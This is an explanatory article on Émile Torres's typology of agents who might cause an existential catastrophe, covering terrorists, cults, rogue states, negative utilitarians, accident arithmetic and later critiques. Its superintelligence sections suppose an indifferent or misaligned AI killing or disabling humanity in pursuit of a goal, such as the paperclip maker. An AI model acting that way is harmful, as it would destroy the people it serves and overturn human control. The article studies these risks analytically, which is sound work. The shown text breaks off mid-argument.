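# Torres's typology of agential risks: who might cause an existential catastrophe

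## What agential risks are and why Torres proposed studying them

An agential risk is the danger that a person, group, state or machine will cause an existential catastrophe with a powerful technology, on purpose or by accident. Émile P. Torres, an American philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, introduced the term in 2016 in existential risk studies, a small academic field about events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its condition. Torres thought researchers in the field had written at length about dangerous technologies but hardly at all about who would use them.

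Torres developed the idea over the course of 2016. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres 2016), a short essay, sketched it in February. *Agential Risks* (Torres 2016) gave the fullest statement in August, with definitions and a typology. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In December, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres 2016) retold the argument for readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and added a calculation about accidents.

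Torres complained that earlier authors mentioned "psychopaths," "hate groups" or "terrorists" without explaining how they differ. For example, in the field's founding paper, *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) warned that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might create a doomsday virus, then discussed the virus without distinguishing among the three, even though a tyrant needs living subjects and a lunatic may not. IEET's (2016) announcement of the August paper compared the field to someone with a gun to their head who studies the gun's mechanism and ignores the person holding it.

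Torres made one exception for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), which had received plenty of attention, though mostly as a technology. Even with this exception, Torres's claim that no scholar had explored the subject was too strong. Bostrom had already separated accidents from deliberate misuse and imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement taking over the world and halting progress permanently. The field lacked a systematic comparison of such actors.

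### Existential risk, tools and agents

Torres took the concept of existential risk from Bostrom but worded it differently. Bostrom's definition covers outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Torres wrote of total annihilation or "a permanent and severe reduction in our quality of life." The second wording also goes back to Bostrom, who, as Torres had noted in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), explains a "terminal" outcome as one that either kills or drastically and permanently lowers quality of life.

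Torres defines an extinction risk as one that would kill everyone, and a stagnation risk as one that humanity would survive in a permanently deprived state, with life opportunities like those of present-day North Koreans or people in the Paleolithic. What counts as stagnation depends on one's view of a good human future. Torres made this point in 2015 with the example of an anarcho-primitivist, who might believe that life reaches its full potential only when humanity returns to hunting and gathering. Such a person could work toward what Torres calls a stagnation catastrophe and regard it as an improvement.

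Some existential risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, come from nature. Others, such as climate change, are side effects of industrial civilization. Agential risks are among the dangers of dual-use technology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power plants can also enrich it for bombs, and the gene-editing technique CRISPR/Cas9 might help a scientist cure a disease or help a terrorist create a new one.

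For Torres, an agent is anything that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, and a tool is any technology that could serve an agent's purposes. The definition of an agent is deliberately broad enough to include machines. Torres counts a narrow AI system as a tool but would count one with at least human-level intelligence as an agent. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later described agential risks as arising when agents willing to destroy the world also have the technological ability to do so. That description leaves out accidents, which the 2016 papers include.

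### Agent-tool coupling

The argument for studying agents runs as follows:

1. Advanced dual-use technologies pose the greatest threat to humanity's future. They are growing more powerful, and small groups and individuals can get hold of some of them more easily than before.
2. A technology of this kind causes a catastrophe only when an agent uses it. Torres calls the pairing an "agent-tool coupling."
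3. Agents differ in ways that affect whether and how they would use a given technology.
4. So an estimate of the risk that looks only at technologies is incomplete, and the types of agent need study of their own.

To support the claim that tools need agents, Torres gives two examples: engineered pandemics require engineers, and a missile launch requires someone to launch the missile. But the person who launches a missile acts at the moment of disaster, whereas the engineer may have built a pathogen years before it leaked, with no wish to release it. If everyone in the causal history of a disaster counts as its agent, the claim is hard to refute but less useful for deciding whom to study. In February Torres had conceded that there might be "one or two exceptions" to the rule, without naming them, but the August paper omits this concession.

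Torres uses a thought experiment to argue that differences between agents matter. World X contains many technologies that could annihilate the species, but its inhabitants are peaceable, compassionate and almost never violent. World Y contains only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Torres argues that Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, though X would seem more dangerous to someone who counted only the technologies. In the *Bulletin* version, nearly every citizen of the peaceful world has access to the weapons, while only a quarter of the other world's population has access to its single weapon, and Torres reaches the same conclusion.

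In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos later combined the two halves of the coupling in one formula. If *E* is the number of entities that control a means of ending civilization, and *P* is the yearly probability that any given one of them uses it, the civilization's median survival time is roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. If a million such entities each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of acting, the median is about 700 years. If only a hundred entities each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, it is about eight months. Sotos also points out that a single entity that is certain to act reduces the survival time to zero, even if the others are restrained, which is a good reason to study unusual agents as well as the average one.

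However, Torres's thought experiment compares two populations as unlike each other as possible, so it cannot show how much real people vary or whether anyone can change them. Torres raised a similar worry in the *Bulletin*, that humans have changed little in 30,000 years while their technologies have changed enormously, so it might seem better to study the technologies. Torres replied that studying people can suggest other ways to reduce risk, such as "moral bioenhancement," the use of drugs or genetic engineering to strengthen empathy and a sense of fairness.

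Psychologists who study a "need for chaos," a desire to begin again by destroying the established order, offer some evidence of variation. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* explains that they treat it as a mindset that differs between individuals and emerges from both personality and circumstances, such as social rejection. If they are right, circumstances might also reduce it. But wanting the established order to fall is very different from wanting everyone dead, and research on the need for chaos can't show how many people want the latter.

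### Terror and error

Even the peaceful inhabitants of world X can make mistakes, and they live among many devices that could make a mistake disastrous. Torres therefore distinguishes terror, a catastrophe that an agent causes on purpose, from error, one that an agent causes by accident. In February, Torres credited the distinction to the astronomer Martin Rees and others. It concerns only the agent's intentions, and an accident can kill everyone as surely as an attack can.

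Some cases fall between the two because someone intends great harm but causes a different catastrophe from the one they planned. A doomsday cult might accidentally release its pathogen while preparing for a planned attack. A state trying to force the world's governments to submit might misjudge how many nuclear missiles it could fire without causing an extinction-level nuclear winter.

Torres argued that far more agents could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would ever do so deliberately. Bostrom had ranked accidents with nanotechnology below malicious misuse because careful engineering could prevent them, although he admitted that real conditions might not allow such care. Two pandemics that may have begun by accident give Torres some support, though neither threatened human survival. Torres cites the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which may trace back to a laboratory mistake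 in the 1970s. The 1977 influenza pandemic is a more direct example. Its strain had circulated in the 1950s, and according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity* the leading explanations are a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial, though its origin is still disputed.

### Who would press the doomsday button?

To isolate deliberate destruction, Torres imagines a future in which every citizen of Earth has access to a "doomsday button" and asks who would push it. Since everyone has the means, only motive separates one person from another. (Critics have doubted whether motive deserves so much attention.)

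If the button kills all humans, it kills the person who presses it. Torres reasons that someone who understands this and presses it anyway must be both suicidal, meaning they place no value on their own survival after the catastrophe, and omnicidal, meaning they want every other human to die. Torres reserves the term "true omnicide" for this combination.

Few familiar enemies meet both conditions. The Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which human extinction would have made impossible. North Korea's leaders may want world domination, but an all-out nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter and worldwide crop failures, and they would then lose the territory they want to control. Torres applies the same reasoning to most terrorists with nationalist, separatist, anarchist or Marxist aims, who want to change the world and therefore need it to survive. The *Bulletin*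 article adds the Islamic State, which wants Muslim control of the Middle East, although the August paper had classed it as an apocalyptic movement.

Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots meet the condition about their own survival, since they accept their own deaths. They are not counterexamples, because they do not want everyone else dead. Torres argues that they die so that their group may live, which the February essay calls "post-conflict group preservation."

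The conditions fit humans better than machines. A superintelligence might survive the catastrophe it caused, so it need not be suicidal. It also need not want anyone dead, since Torres thinks it would more likely destroy humanity because people stood in the way of some other goal. Such a machine would be an agent under the same paper's definitions, yet it could cause extinction without meeting either condition. In principle, the conditions also miss a human who did not want everyone to die but would accept that outcome to achieve something else.

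The requirements for causing stagnation are looser. Torres writes that the agent could be suicidal, omnicidal or neither, "but not both," since someone who was both would be aiming at extinction. A saboteur might try to cripple civilization permanently without hurting anybody. Another might die in the attempt, or attack other people to achieve it. Torres uses "omnicidal" loosely here, because attacking other people is much less than wanting all of them to die. Such agents share an ideology that rules out a posthuman future, one in which technology has raised human capacities beyond their natural limits. States, which the extinction test excluded, become possible agents again, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be a stagnation catastrophe that the dictator would survive.

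### The arithmetic of accidents

None of these conditions applies to someone who presses the button by mistake. In the *Bulletin*, Torres imagines an Earth of 10 billion people on which just 500, or 0.000005 percent, have a doomsday button. Each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it accidentally. The chance that a given holder gets through the decade without a mistake is 0.99. The chance that all 500 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7 percent. The probability that at least one of them presses the button is therefore

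1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99.3 percent.

Torres concludes that if such technologies spread widely, error could be a greater threat than terror. The 1 percent is a stipulation, however, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same 500 people, other values give very different futures:

| Chance of an accident, per person per decade | Chance of catastrophe in a decade | Chance of catastrophe in a century |
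|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Cutting the chance of failure a hundredfold, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, lowers the risk of existential catastrophe within a decade from near certainty to about 5 percent. That is still alarmingly high, and the cumulative risk keeps growing over time.

The multiplication also assumes that the holders' accidents are independent, which Sotos states in his model but Torres does not. If all 500 buttons ran on the same faulty software, either all of them would misfire or none would. Each holder would still have a 1 percent chance of disaster per decade, but the risk to the whole world would also be 1 percent. Shared training, equipment and warnings would put the world's risk in most real cases somewhere between 1 percent and 99.3 percent.

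Biosafety researchers have used the same formula with real data. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) started from four undetected or unreported infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work in the United States, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories over ten years, that gives an 18 percent chance of at least one escape. The rate is about 2 percent per laboratory per decade, which makes Torres's 1 percent look less arbitrary. But an escape is much less dangerous than the press of a doomsday button. Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic at 1 to 30 percent, and very few pandemics could end a civilization. The escape rates are also uncertain. Undark reported that Klotz now calls a set of estimates he made in 2012 out of date.

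Torres sees no connection between being good and being careful, so even a population as gentle as that of world X might destroy itself by accident. In December they suggested cognitive enhancement as a remedy, citing studies that link general intelligence to fewer accidents. Four months earlier they had argued nearly the opposite about superintelligence, noting that the most intelligent species on Earth is also the one that caused climate change. On either view, a typology that sorts agents by what they want is of little use for assessing accidental catastrophe, because that risk depends on how many people are able to cause one and how reliably they avoid doing so.

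## The types of actor and how the list changed

In an August 2016 paper, Torres listed five types of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres did not intend the list to be exhaustive. Torres holds that a person who sets out to cause extinction must be both suicidal and omnicidal, but most of the paper's examples lack at least one of these traits. Several belong on the list only because they might cause stagnation.

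### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is the only type without a historical case. Torres thinks a superintelligence could be hostile, either because its programmers wanted it to be or because they made a mistake. Programmers who made it hostile on purpose would also be agential risks, even if the superintelligence itself killed people.

Torres argues that an indifferent machine is the more likely danger, drawing on Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis," which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs atoms, and human bodies are a source of them, but the machine meets neither of Torres's conditions.

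In another of Torres's examples, a superintelligence has the goal of eliminating human sadness. It might cause extinction by killing everyone, since there is no human sadness without humans, or stagnation by putting electrodes in people's brains and leaving them "too paralyzed by pleasure to live meaningful lives."

Much of the entry on superintelligence concerns its abilities. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's worth of thinking in 31 seconds, and a mind built differently might form concepts that no human could. These are reasons to fear a superintelligence whatever its motives, so they don't fit well in a typology that otherwise sorts agents by motive.

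### Idiosyncratic actors

Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons for wanting to destroy humanity or civilization. Torres thinks this type may have the most potential members. The main examples are Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 and then killed themselves. They had also planted propane bombs that might have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria but failed to explode. Torres says that if they had hated the whole world and had a doomsday button, they would plausibly have pressed it.

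Harris and Klebold were certainly suicidal, but in the August paper Torres only supposes that they hated all humanity. Torres offered better evidence in a 2018 survey, *Who would destroy the world? Omnicidal agents and related phenomena*, which drew on diaries in which Harris wrote of wanting to kill mankind. However, the motives Torres suggested in 2016 count against the idea that they would have pressed the button. Torres thought the two wanted to show their bullies "who's boss" and to match the spectacle of the Oklahoma City bombing, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to impress.

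Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, had a long zoning dispute with his town. In 2004 he armored a bulldozer, spent more than two hours knocking down buildings, and shot himself when it got stuck. No one else died. Some sympathetic residents said he had tried not to hurt anyone, though he had fired at propane tanks, which could have killed people if they had exploded. In February Torres used him to illustrate people with "a death wish for humanity." By August Torres was using him as a model for someone who might destroy civilization without meaning to kill anyone. The second reading, in which he is suicidal but not omnicidal, fits the facts better. Heemeyer also believed that God had asked him to do it, so he could almost have been classed as a religious terrorist.

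Torres expected readers to dismiss such cases as anecdotes, and replied that if one person could destroy the world, the outliers are the people to worry about. That is a good reason to study them. But using the Columbine shooters or Heemeyer as evidence about who might end the world requires guessing what they would have done with a far more powerful weapon, and whether they would have wanted to use it on everyone.

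### Ecoterrorists

To explain the ecoterrorist's motive, Torres imagines scientists discovering that the American cockroach had halved the world's population of wild vertebrates in forty years and started a mass extinction. People would try to exterminate the cockroach. Humans actually caused this damage, and a radical environmentalist who thinks humans have no more intrinsic value than other creatures might conclude that we should be exterminated. Torres acknowledges that most environmentalists are peaceful. Even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which would like humans to die out, rejects violence and coercion.

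In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded programs about reversing civilization and ending human births. Police shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone on the planet. That differs from pressing a button that kills everyone, including the person who presses it. Someone who sterilized everyone could live to old age and need not want any living person to die, so Torres's two conditions apply only to extinctions that kill the people alive at the time.

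The 2018 survey included a closer match, the Gaia Liberation Front, whose stated mission is human extinction. The group favored a virus that would infect only humans, because it thought mass suicide was impractical and nuclear war would do too much harm to other life. It is known for its writings rather than for any attack.

Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," killed three people with homemade bombs and wanted to bring down industrial society. Torres writes that Kaczynski wanted neither suicide nor human extinction, but would probably have pressed a button to end technological civilization. In December Torres used him to show how a typology could help security agencies. Someone like Kaczynski would be unlikely to experiment with self-replicating nanobots that could consume the environment, but might use a pathogen or nuclear weapons to wreck the global economy. This prediction depends on Kaczynski's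 particular goal, however, and the ecoterrorist category also includes people who want extinction and might choose other weapons.

### Religious terrorists

Torres considers religious terrorists more dangerous than political ones because some of them care more about the afterlife than about this world. Torres worries most about apocalyptic groups and divides them into those that advocated something like omnicide and those that advocated mass suicide.

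Heaven's Gate is the main example of a suicidal group. In 1997, 39 of its members killed themselves in the belief that they would board a spacecraft trailing the Hale-Bopp comet. They thought the world was about to be "recycled," but they did not try to destroy it. Torres also mentions the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God in Uganda. This group fits less well because, by Torres's account, it slaughtered 778 people after a failed prophecy.

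The Islamic State is one of Torres's examples of a nearly omnicidal group. Its members expected to defeat the "Romans" (the West) at Dabiq in Syria. Part of the victorious army would then take Istanbul, the Antichrist would appear, Jesus would return, and God would judge those who rejected Islam. For this prophecy to be fulfilled, an army of believers must survive the battle.

Torres concedes that no notable apocalyptic group has combined suicide with omnicide, but thinks one could still emerge. The category also includes people who are not terrorists. Nonviolent Islamists want Islamic law to govern the world, and "dominionist" Christians in the United States want biblical law to govern society. Torres counts both as potential causes of stagnation.

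### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted

Aum Shinrikyo is the most serious religious case because it had both a prophecy of global destruction and a program to make chemical and biological weapons. Shoko Asahara founded the Japanese movement in the 1980s, drawing on Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas. In March 1995, its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Torres describes the attack as an attempt to "knock over the first domino of the apocalypse."

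Others have interpreted Aum similarly. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton told *Tricycle*, a Buddhist magazine, that Aum wanted to cleanse the world by destroying it. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, the group hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, from which Asahara would emerge as a new Christ.

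Members of Aum were more hopeful. For *Terror in the Mind of God*, Juergensmeyer (2000) interviewed officials at the group's Tokyo headquarters and a former member he calls Takeshi Nakamura. Asahara had taught that people with "great karma" and those under Aum's protection would survive Armageddon and create a new human world. Nakamura longed to be one of them. When he heard about the gas attack, he thought Armageddon had begun, and he and his colleagues suspected that the Japanese government had attacked its own people. But he had joined only two months earlier and knew nothing of the plot, so his account is better evidence of what ordinary members hoped than of what the leaders planned.

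According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara at first taught that Aum could prevent a catastrophe by leading enough people to enlightenment. After the group's humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 election, he announced that only his followers would be saved, and Aum began making weapons. He had also developed a doctrine called *poa*, which held that killing someone could save them from bad karma and give them a better rebirth. Aum believed that everyone outside the movement was accumulating such karma, so *poa* could justify killing almost anyone. This is close to a rationale for omnicide, but it exempted Aum's loyal members.

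The World Religions and Spirituality Project thinks the subway attack was more likely an attempt to disrupt the police than the opening of a cosmic war. Its reasons are that Asahara learned on March 18 that the police would probably raid Aum, and that the attack came two days later at a station next to police headquarters.

These accounts disagree about whether Aum meant to start the apocalypse, but none of them describes Aum as seeking a world without people. In Lifton's account, a "pure, new people" would arise after the destruction, and in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's, Asahara would survive it. Even Torres reports the prophecy that some would survive, citing a later edition of Juergensmeyer's book. Aum is good evidence that a group may want a global war and try to arm itself for one, but it is not an example of true omnicide.

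### The trouble with "apocalyptic"

Calling Aum apocalyptic does not show what it wanted, and some scholars of religion doubt that the word is useful. Meggitt (2020), in *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"*, found that terrorism researchers use it in at least three ways. Some mean only that an attack is catastrophic, others add features such as a desire to bring about a new world, and others mean a connection with ancient apocalyptic texts. Researchers also tend to assume that apocalyptic beliefs dominate everything a group does, but Meggitt points out that believers may hold them half-heartedly and that groups are often most violent when these beliefs are fading.

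Meggitt criticizes Frances Flannery, whose book on apocalyptic terrorism was one of Torres's main sources on ecoterrorism. Flannery emphasized a line from the Book of Revelation in the manifesto of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Breivik quotes Revelation only once in 1,518 pages, as often as he quotes Tennyson. Meggitt calls the readiness to see existential threats everywhere "pale horse syndrome," after the verse Breivik quoted, and proposes a moratorium on the term "apocalyptic terrorism." In his longer article, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, he accepts that researchers are unlikely to give up the term and asks them to define it more narrowly.

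Meggitt doubts that a term tied to Revelation can help explain movements from Buddhist cultures, which often see time as cyclical, but this point applies less well to Aum, because Asahara himself borrowed the word "Armageddon" from Revelation. Meggitt's criticism applies more strongly to Torres's forecasts. Torres expected climate change, population growth and new technologies to produce more apocalyptic movements, and cited polls to show that belief in the end times was already common. In 2010, 41 percent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In 2012, 83 percent of people in Afghanistan expected the Mahdi, Islam's messianic figure, to come in their lifetimes. Almost none of these people try to hasten the end of the world, so the polls are weak evidence of how many terrorists there will be.

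### Rogue states

Torres includes states only because one of them might establish a permanent worldwide dictatorship. North Korea, for example, might somehow become a world government and keep absolute control until the Earth became unlivable. The state need not start out as a rogue, since a demagogue might seize control of a benevolent world government that had grown out of the United Nations or the European Union.

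In February Torres had left states off the list and called a North Korean takeover of the world only arguably "near-existential." The place of states in the August paper is still uncertain. In its conclusion, Torres writes that most states and terrorists are unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe on purpose and contrasts them with "at least five types" of agent that could want to, even though states are one of the five.

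### Later versions of the list

In December Torres left states out again and added negative utilitarians. Negative utilitarianism is the view that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering, and strong versions seem to favor a world with no one in it. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958, in a reply to Karl Popper. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the human race instantly and painlessly, and argued that negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to use it. Smart called such a person a "world-exploder."

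The world-exploder meets both of Torres's conditions, since he must accept his own death and seek everyone else's. But Smart invented him to show that the theory had an absurd consequence, which is no evidence that its supporters would act on it. (The 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, by a man with related beliefs later gave the category a real case to consider.)

Even a committed negative utilitarian would have reasons to hesitate. Torres notes that such a person would prefer a weapon very likely to kill everyone, because one that left survivors could increase suffering. A negative utilitarian without a reliable weapon should therefore not make the attempt. Killing only humans would also leave animals to suffer, which matters if the aim is, as Torres puts it, to minimize all the suffering in the universe.

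In 2017 Torres published a textbook, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, that discussed agential risk at length. Umbrello (2018), in *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, quotes its version of agent-tool coupling, which holds that "under normal circumstances" a technology can do harm only through an agent. The qualifier restored the possibility of exceptions, which Torres had allowed in February 2016 and omitted that August.

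The list that later writers often attribute to the 2016 paper comes from two 2018 papers, *Agential risks and information hazards* and the survey of omnicidal agents. These papers placed negative utilitarians under "misguided moral actors" and changed superintelligence to "value-misaligned" superintelligence, meaning a machine whose goals conflict with human values. The new name fits the paperclip maker, which is dangerous without being hostile. It is a poorer fit for a well-meaning superintelligence that destroys humanity by mistake, a possibility Torres had raised in August 2016. The papers also added hostile extraterrestrials. In August 2016, Torres had grouped accidental contact with hostile aliens with climate change, as risks that are by-products of human activity.

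| Version | What it lists |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Artificial intelligence; suicidal groups or individuals with a death wish for humanity; ecoterrorists; apocalyptic religious groups |
| August 2016 | Superintelligence; idiosyncratic actors; ecoterrorists; religious terrorists; rogue states |
| December 2016 | Superintelligence; idiosyncratic agents; ecoterrorists; apocalyptic terrorists; negative utilitarians |
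| 2018 | Value-misaligned superintelligence; idiosyncratic actors; ecoterrorists; apocalyptic terrorists; misguided moral actors; hostile extraterrestrials |
| 2023 | Four goals: killing a large part of humanity; destroying civilization; starting global violence or an apocalyptic war; causing human extinction |

The 2023 chapter instead sorts agents by their goals, which Torres argues are largely independent of motives and need their own typology. Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front had similar motives but different goals, and a future Heemeyer might share Kaczynski's goal for purely personal reasons. Aum, as Lifton understands it, fits the goal of starting an apocalyptic war much better than it fits extinction. The 2018 survey had already distinguished omnicidal, mass genocidal, anti-civilizational and apocalyptic beliefs, which correspond closely to the four goals.

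The new typology also covers more people. In February 2016 Torres had excluded Breivik and al-Qaeda because they might cause a global catastrophe but would not want an existential one. Killing a large part of humanity is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can recover. The 2023 chapter also considers Luke Kemp's "Agents of Doom," the powerful institutions that Kemp holds most responsible for catastrophic risk. The chapter dates Torres's own approach to 2018, two years after the first papers.

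### The posthuman standard

By 2023 Torres had also rejected transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the natural limits of the human body and mind. This view had influenced the original list in the 2016 papers. Torres had defined stagnation by its effect on quality of life, but assumed that anyone trying to cause it would have an ideology that ruled out a posthuman future.

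These two standards can lead to different conclusions. If a rich, free and peaceful world permanently banned radical human enhancement, nothing terrible would have happened by the first standard, because no one's quality of life would have fallen. By the second, the people who campaigned for the ban would look like agents of stagnation.

Torres's extinction cases would count as existential catastrophes even without the posthuman standard. So would the permanent dictatorship, which would be dreadful by almost anyone's values. Kaczynski could also stay on the list, because a world without modern medicine would be much worse for most people. The religious movements are harder to judge. Torres objects that they would destroy democracy, free speech and scientific inquiry, which are losses by liberal as well as transhumanist standards. But if their rule left people comfortable and healthy, it would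 be much less clear that they had caused an existential catastrophe, unless the loss of a posthuman future counted as one.

Torres now regards that future as a dangerous ideal. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (2023), they say they were a "true believer" in longtermism, a movement that gives great moral weight to the far future, until they turned against it in 2019. They worry that people who expect a posthuman utopia might use extreme violence to protect it.

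Torres takes an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. In it, the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If the future could contain 10^16 people, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. A president who took this arithmetic literally might destroy the whole country to stop one man. The president would be acting to save the posthuman future that Torres treated as worth protecting in the 2016 typology, and would be neither suicidal nor omnicidal.

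## Objections about capability, numbers and powerful institutions

Most of those who responded to Torres's idea changed it or questioned part of it. Umbrello was the most approving. In his review of Torres's 2017 textbook, he called agential risk a "welcome and novel inclusion," and his only specific criticism was that the word "posthuman" was ambiguous. But he worked at IEET, whose journal published the August 2016 paper, and he did not test the typology against evidence.

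Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher on existential risk, expanded the August list in *The map of agents which may create x-risks*. He added superpowers, which he blamed for most of the global risks of the twentieth century, and corporations, because they were leading the development of advanced AI. He also added people who might build a doomsday weapon to blackmail the world. A blackmailer meets neither of Torres's conditions, because he wants to live and wants everyone else to stay alive and obey him, but he could still destroy humanity if his bluff failed.

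The idea also reached terrorism research. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) asked whether terrorists could destroy humanity. They thanked Torres for pointing them to negative utilitarianism as a possible motive and cited the 2017 textbook rather than the 2016 paper.

### Capability

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify several motives, including negative utilitarianism, extreme environmentalism and "cathartic utopianism," the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. One of their examples is close to Torres's thought experiment, though it falls far short of killing everyone. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said that if he had a button that would kill millions of people, he would sacrifice himself to press it. In 1989 a writer in the *Earth First! Journal* asked for research on a virus that would eliminate only humans.

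But they found no group able to act on such a wish. They write that terrorists' ambition to cause existential harm "has historically vastly outweighed their capability." They also describe three ways terrorists might still cause such harm.

The most obvious way a small group could cause an existential catastrophe is through an attack. Among existing weapons, only biological ones might let a small group threaten humanity directly, because organisms reproduce and spread by themselves. But natural limits on disease and human efforts to contain it make extinction very hard to cause, and experts disagree about how far biotechnology will change that. Terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons to end civilization, so they would have to trick states into using theirs. That would depend on political leaders reacting as the terrorists hoped, probably during an international crisis.

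Terrorists might also kill everyone indirectly, by sabotaging a measure that protects humanity. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, a sympathizer inside NASA could ruin the mission to deflect it. This might take only modest skill, but it depends on such an asteroid approaching. Astronomers don't expect 2022 AP7, an asteroid more than a kilometer wide that they discovered in 2022, to cross Earth's orbit for centuries. Sabotage also achieves little when there is time to recover. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, for example, governments could reschedule it.

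Finally, terrorists with ordinary goals might leave the world less able to cope with other dangers. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this "systemic harm." After a limited biological attack, for example, governments might restrict research so severely that scientists could not respond to a much worse natural pandemic.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of existential harm from terrorism is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term." An attack requires extraordinary skill, and the other two routes require extraordinary circumstances. They call their comparison of the routes preliminary, and they base it on judgment rather than calculated probabilities.

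This is a good reason not to read Torres's typology as a list of present threats. It is a weaker objection to Torres's main argument, which concerned a future in which destructive technology is much easier to obtain. Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that new technology may lower the barriers considerably. Their conclusion also covers only terrorists and similar violent actors, not states or careless scientists, and Torres thought accidents were more likely than deliberate destruction.

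However, the typology has a gap, because people can cause a catastrophe through sabotage or systemic harm without wanting one. Radical environmentalists who would never press a doomsday button might sabotage a project to cool the planet artificially because they feared its side effects. If only that project was preventing disaster, the sabotage could cause an existential catastrophe.

### Numbers

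In 2003, Martin Rees used the image of a doomsday button to warn that with "millions of independent fingers on the button," one person's irrational act or mistake could be enough. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that among 8 billion people at least a handful will want to exterminate humanity, out of despair, delusion or a private system of belief. If so, it may not matter much which type they belong to. Turchin concluded that in a future where even teenagers have dangerous technology, "only the number of agents with risky tech will matter."

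By Sotos's formula this is not quite right, because halving each person's chance of acting helps exactly as much as halving the number of people. But if all 8 billion people had a doomsday button and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of pressing it, the expected number of presses would be eight a year. To reduce the yearly risk to about 1 percent, the chance per person would have to fall to roughly one in 800 billion. Psychology is unlikely to achieve that, so in such a world restricting access would matter far more than understanding motives.

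Motives matter more if destroying the world takes several people. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it currently does, or at least that it would be much easier for a group than for an individual. People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and thrill-seeking, but few of these would lead someone to accept the end of the world. Members of a group trying to destroy the world would need to share an ideology that called for it, and few such ideologies exist.

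According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), lone attackers carried out 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the previous five years, and they were three times as likely as groups to succeed. But being able to keep a shooting secret does not give someone the skills of a weapons laboratory, so a lone attacker would still need a group to cause an existential catastrophe unless technology supplied those skills.

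Motives can also help investigators guess which weapons a group would choose. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it had no use for a weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable. Torres had made a similar prediction about Kaczynski.

Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend that governments assign intelligence or police officers to look for groups with existential aims. They would include groups that have active apocalyptic beliefs but have never committed terrorism, and they acknowledge that watching these groups could violate freedom of religion and speech. This monitoring could also waste a great deal of effort, because few of the many people who expect the end times try to bring them about.

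### Strong actors and weak ones

The argument from numbers assumes that everyone with access to a technology is equally able to use it. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) dropped this assumption and asked whether a biological attack was more likely to come from many weak actors or a few powerful ones.

In their model, an actor who intends to cause a biological event must complete a chain of steps to do so. Power follows a power law, so a few actors have a great deal of it and most have little. The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The steps are independent, so the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step.

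An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose one strong actor has a 0.9 chance of completing each step, while 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.3 chance. Over ten steps, the strong actor's chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The expected number of successes among all the weak actors is 10,000 × 0.3^10, or about 0.06. The strong actor is the greater danger, although the weak ones are 10,000 times as numerous. Shorter chains reverse the result:

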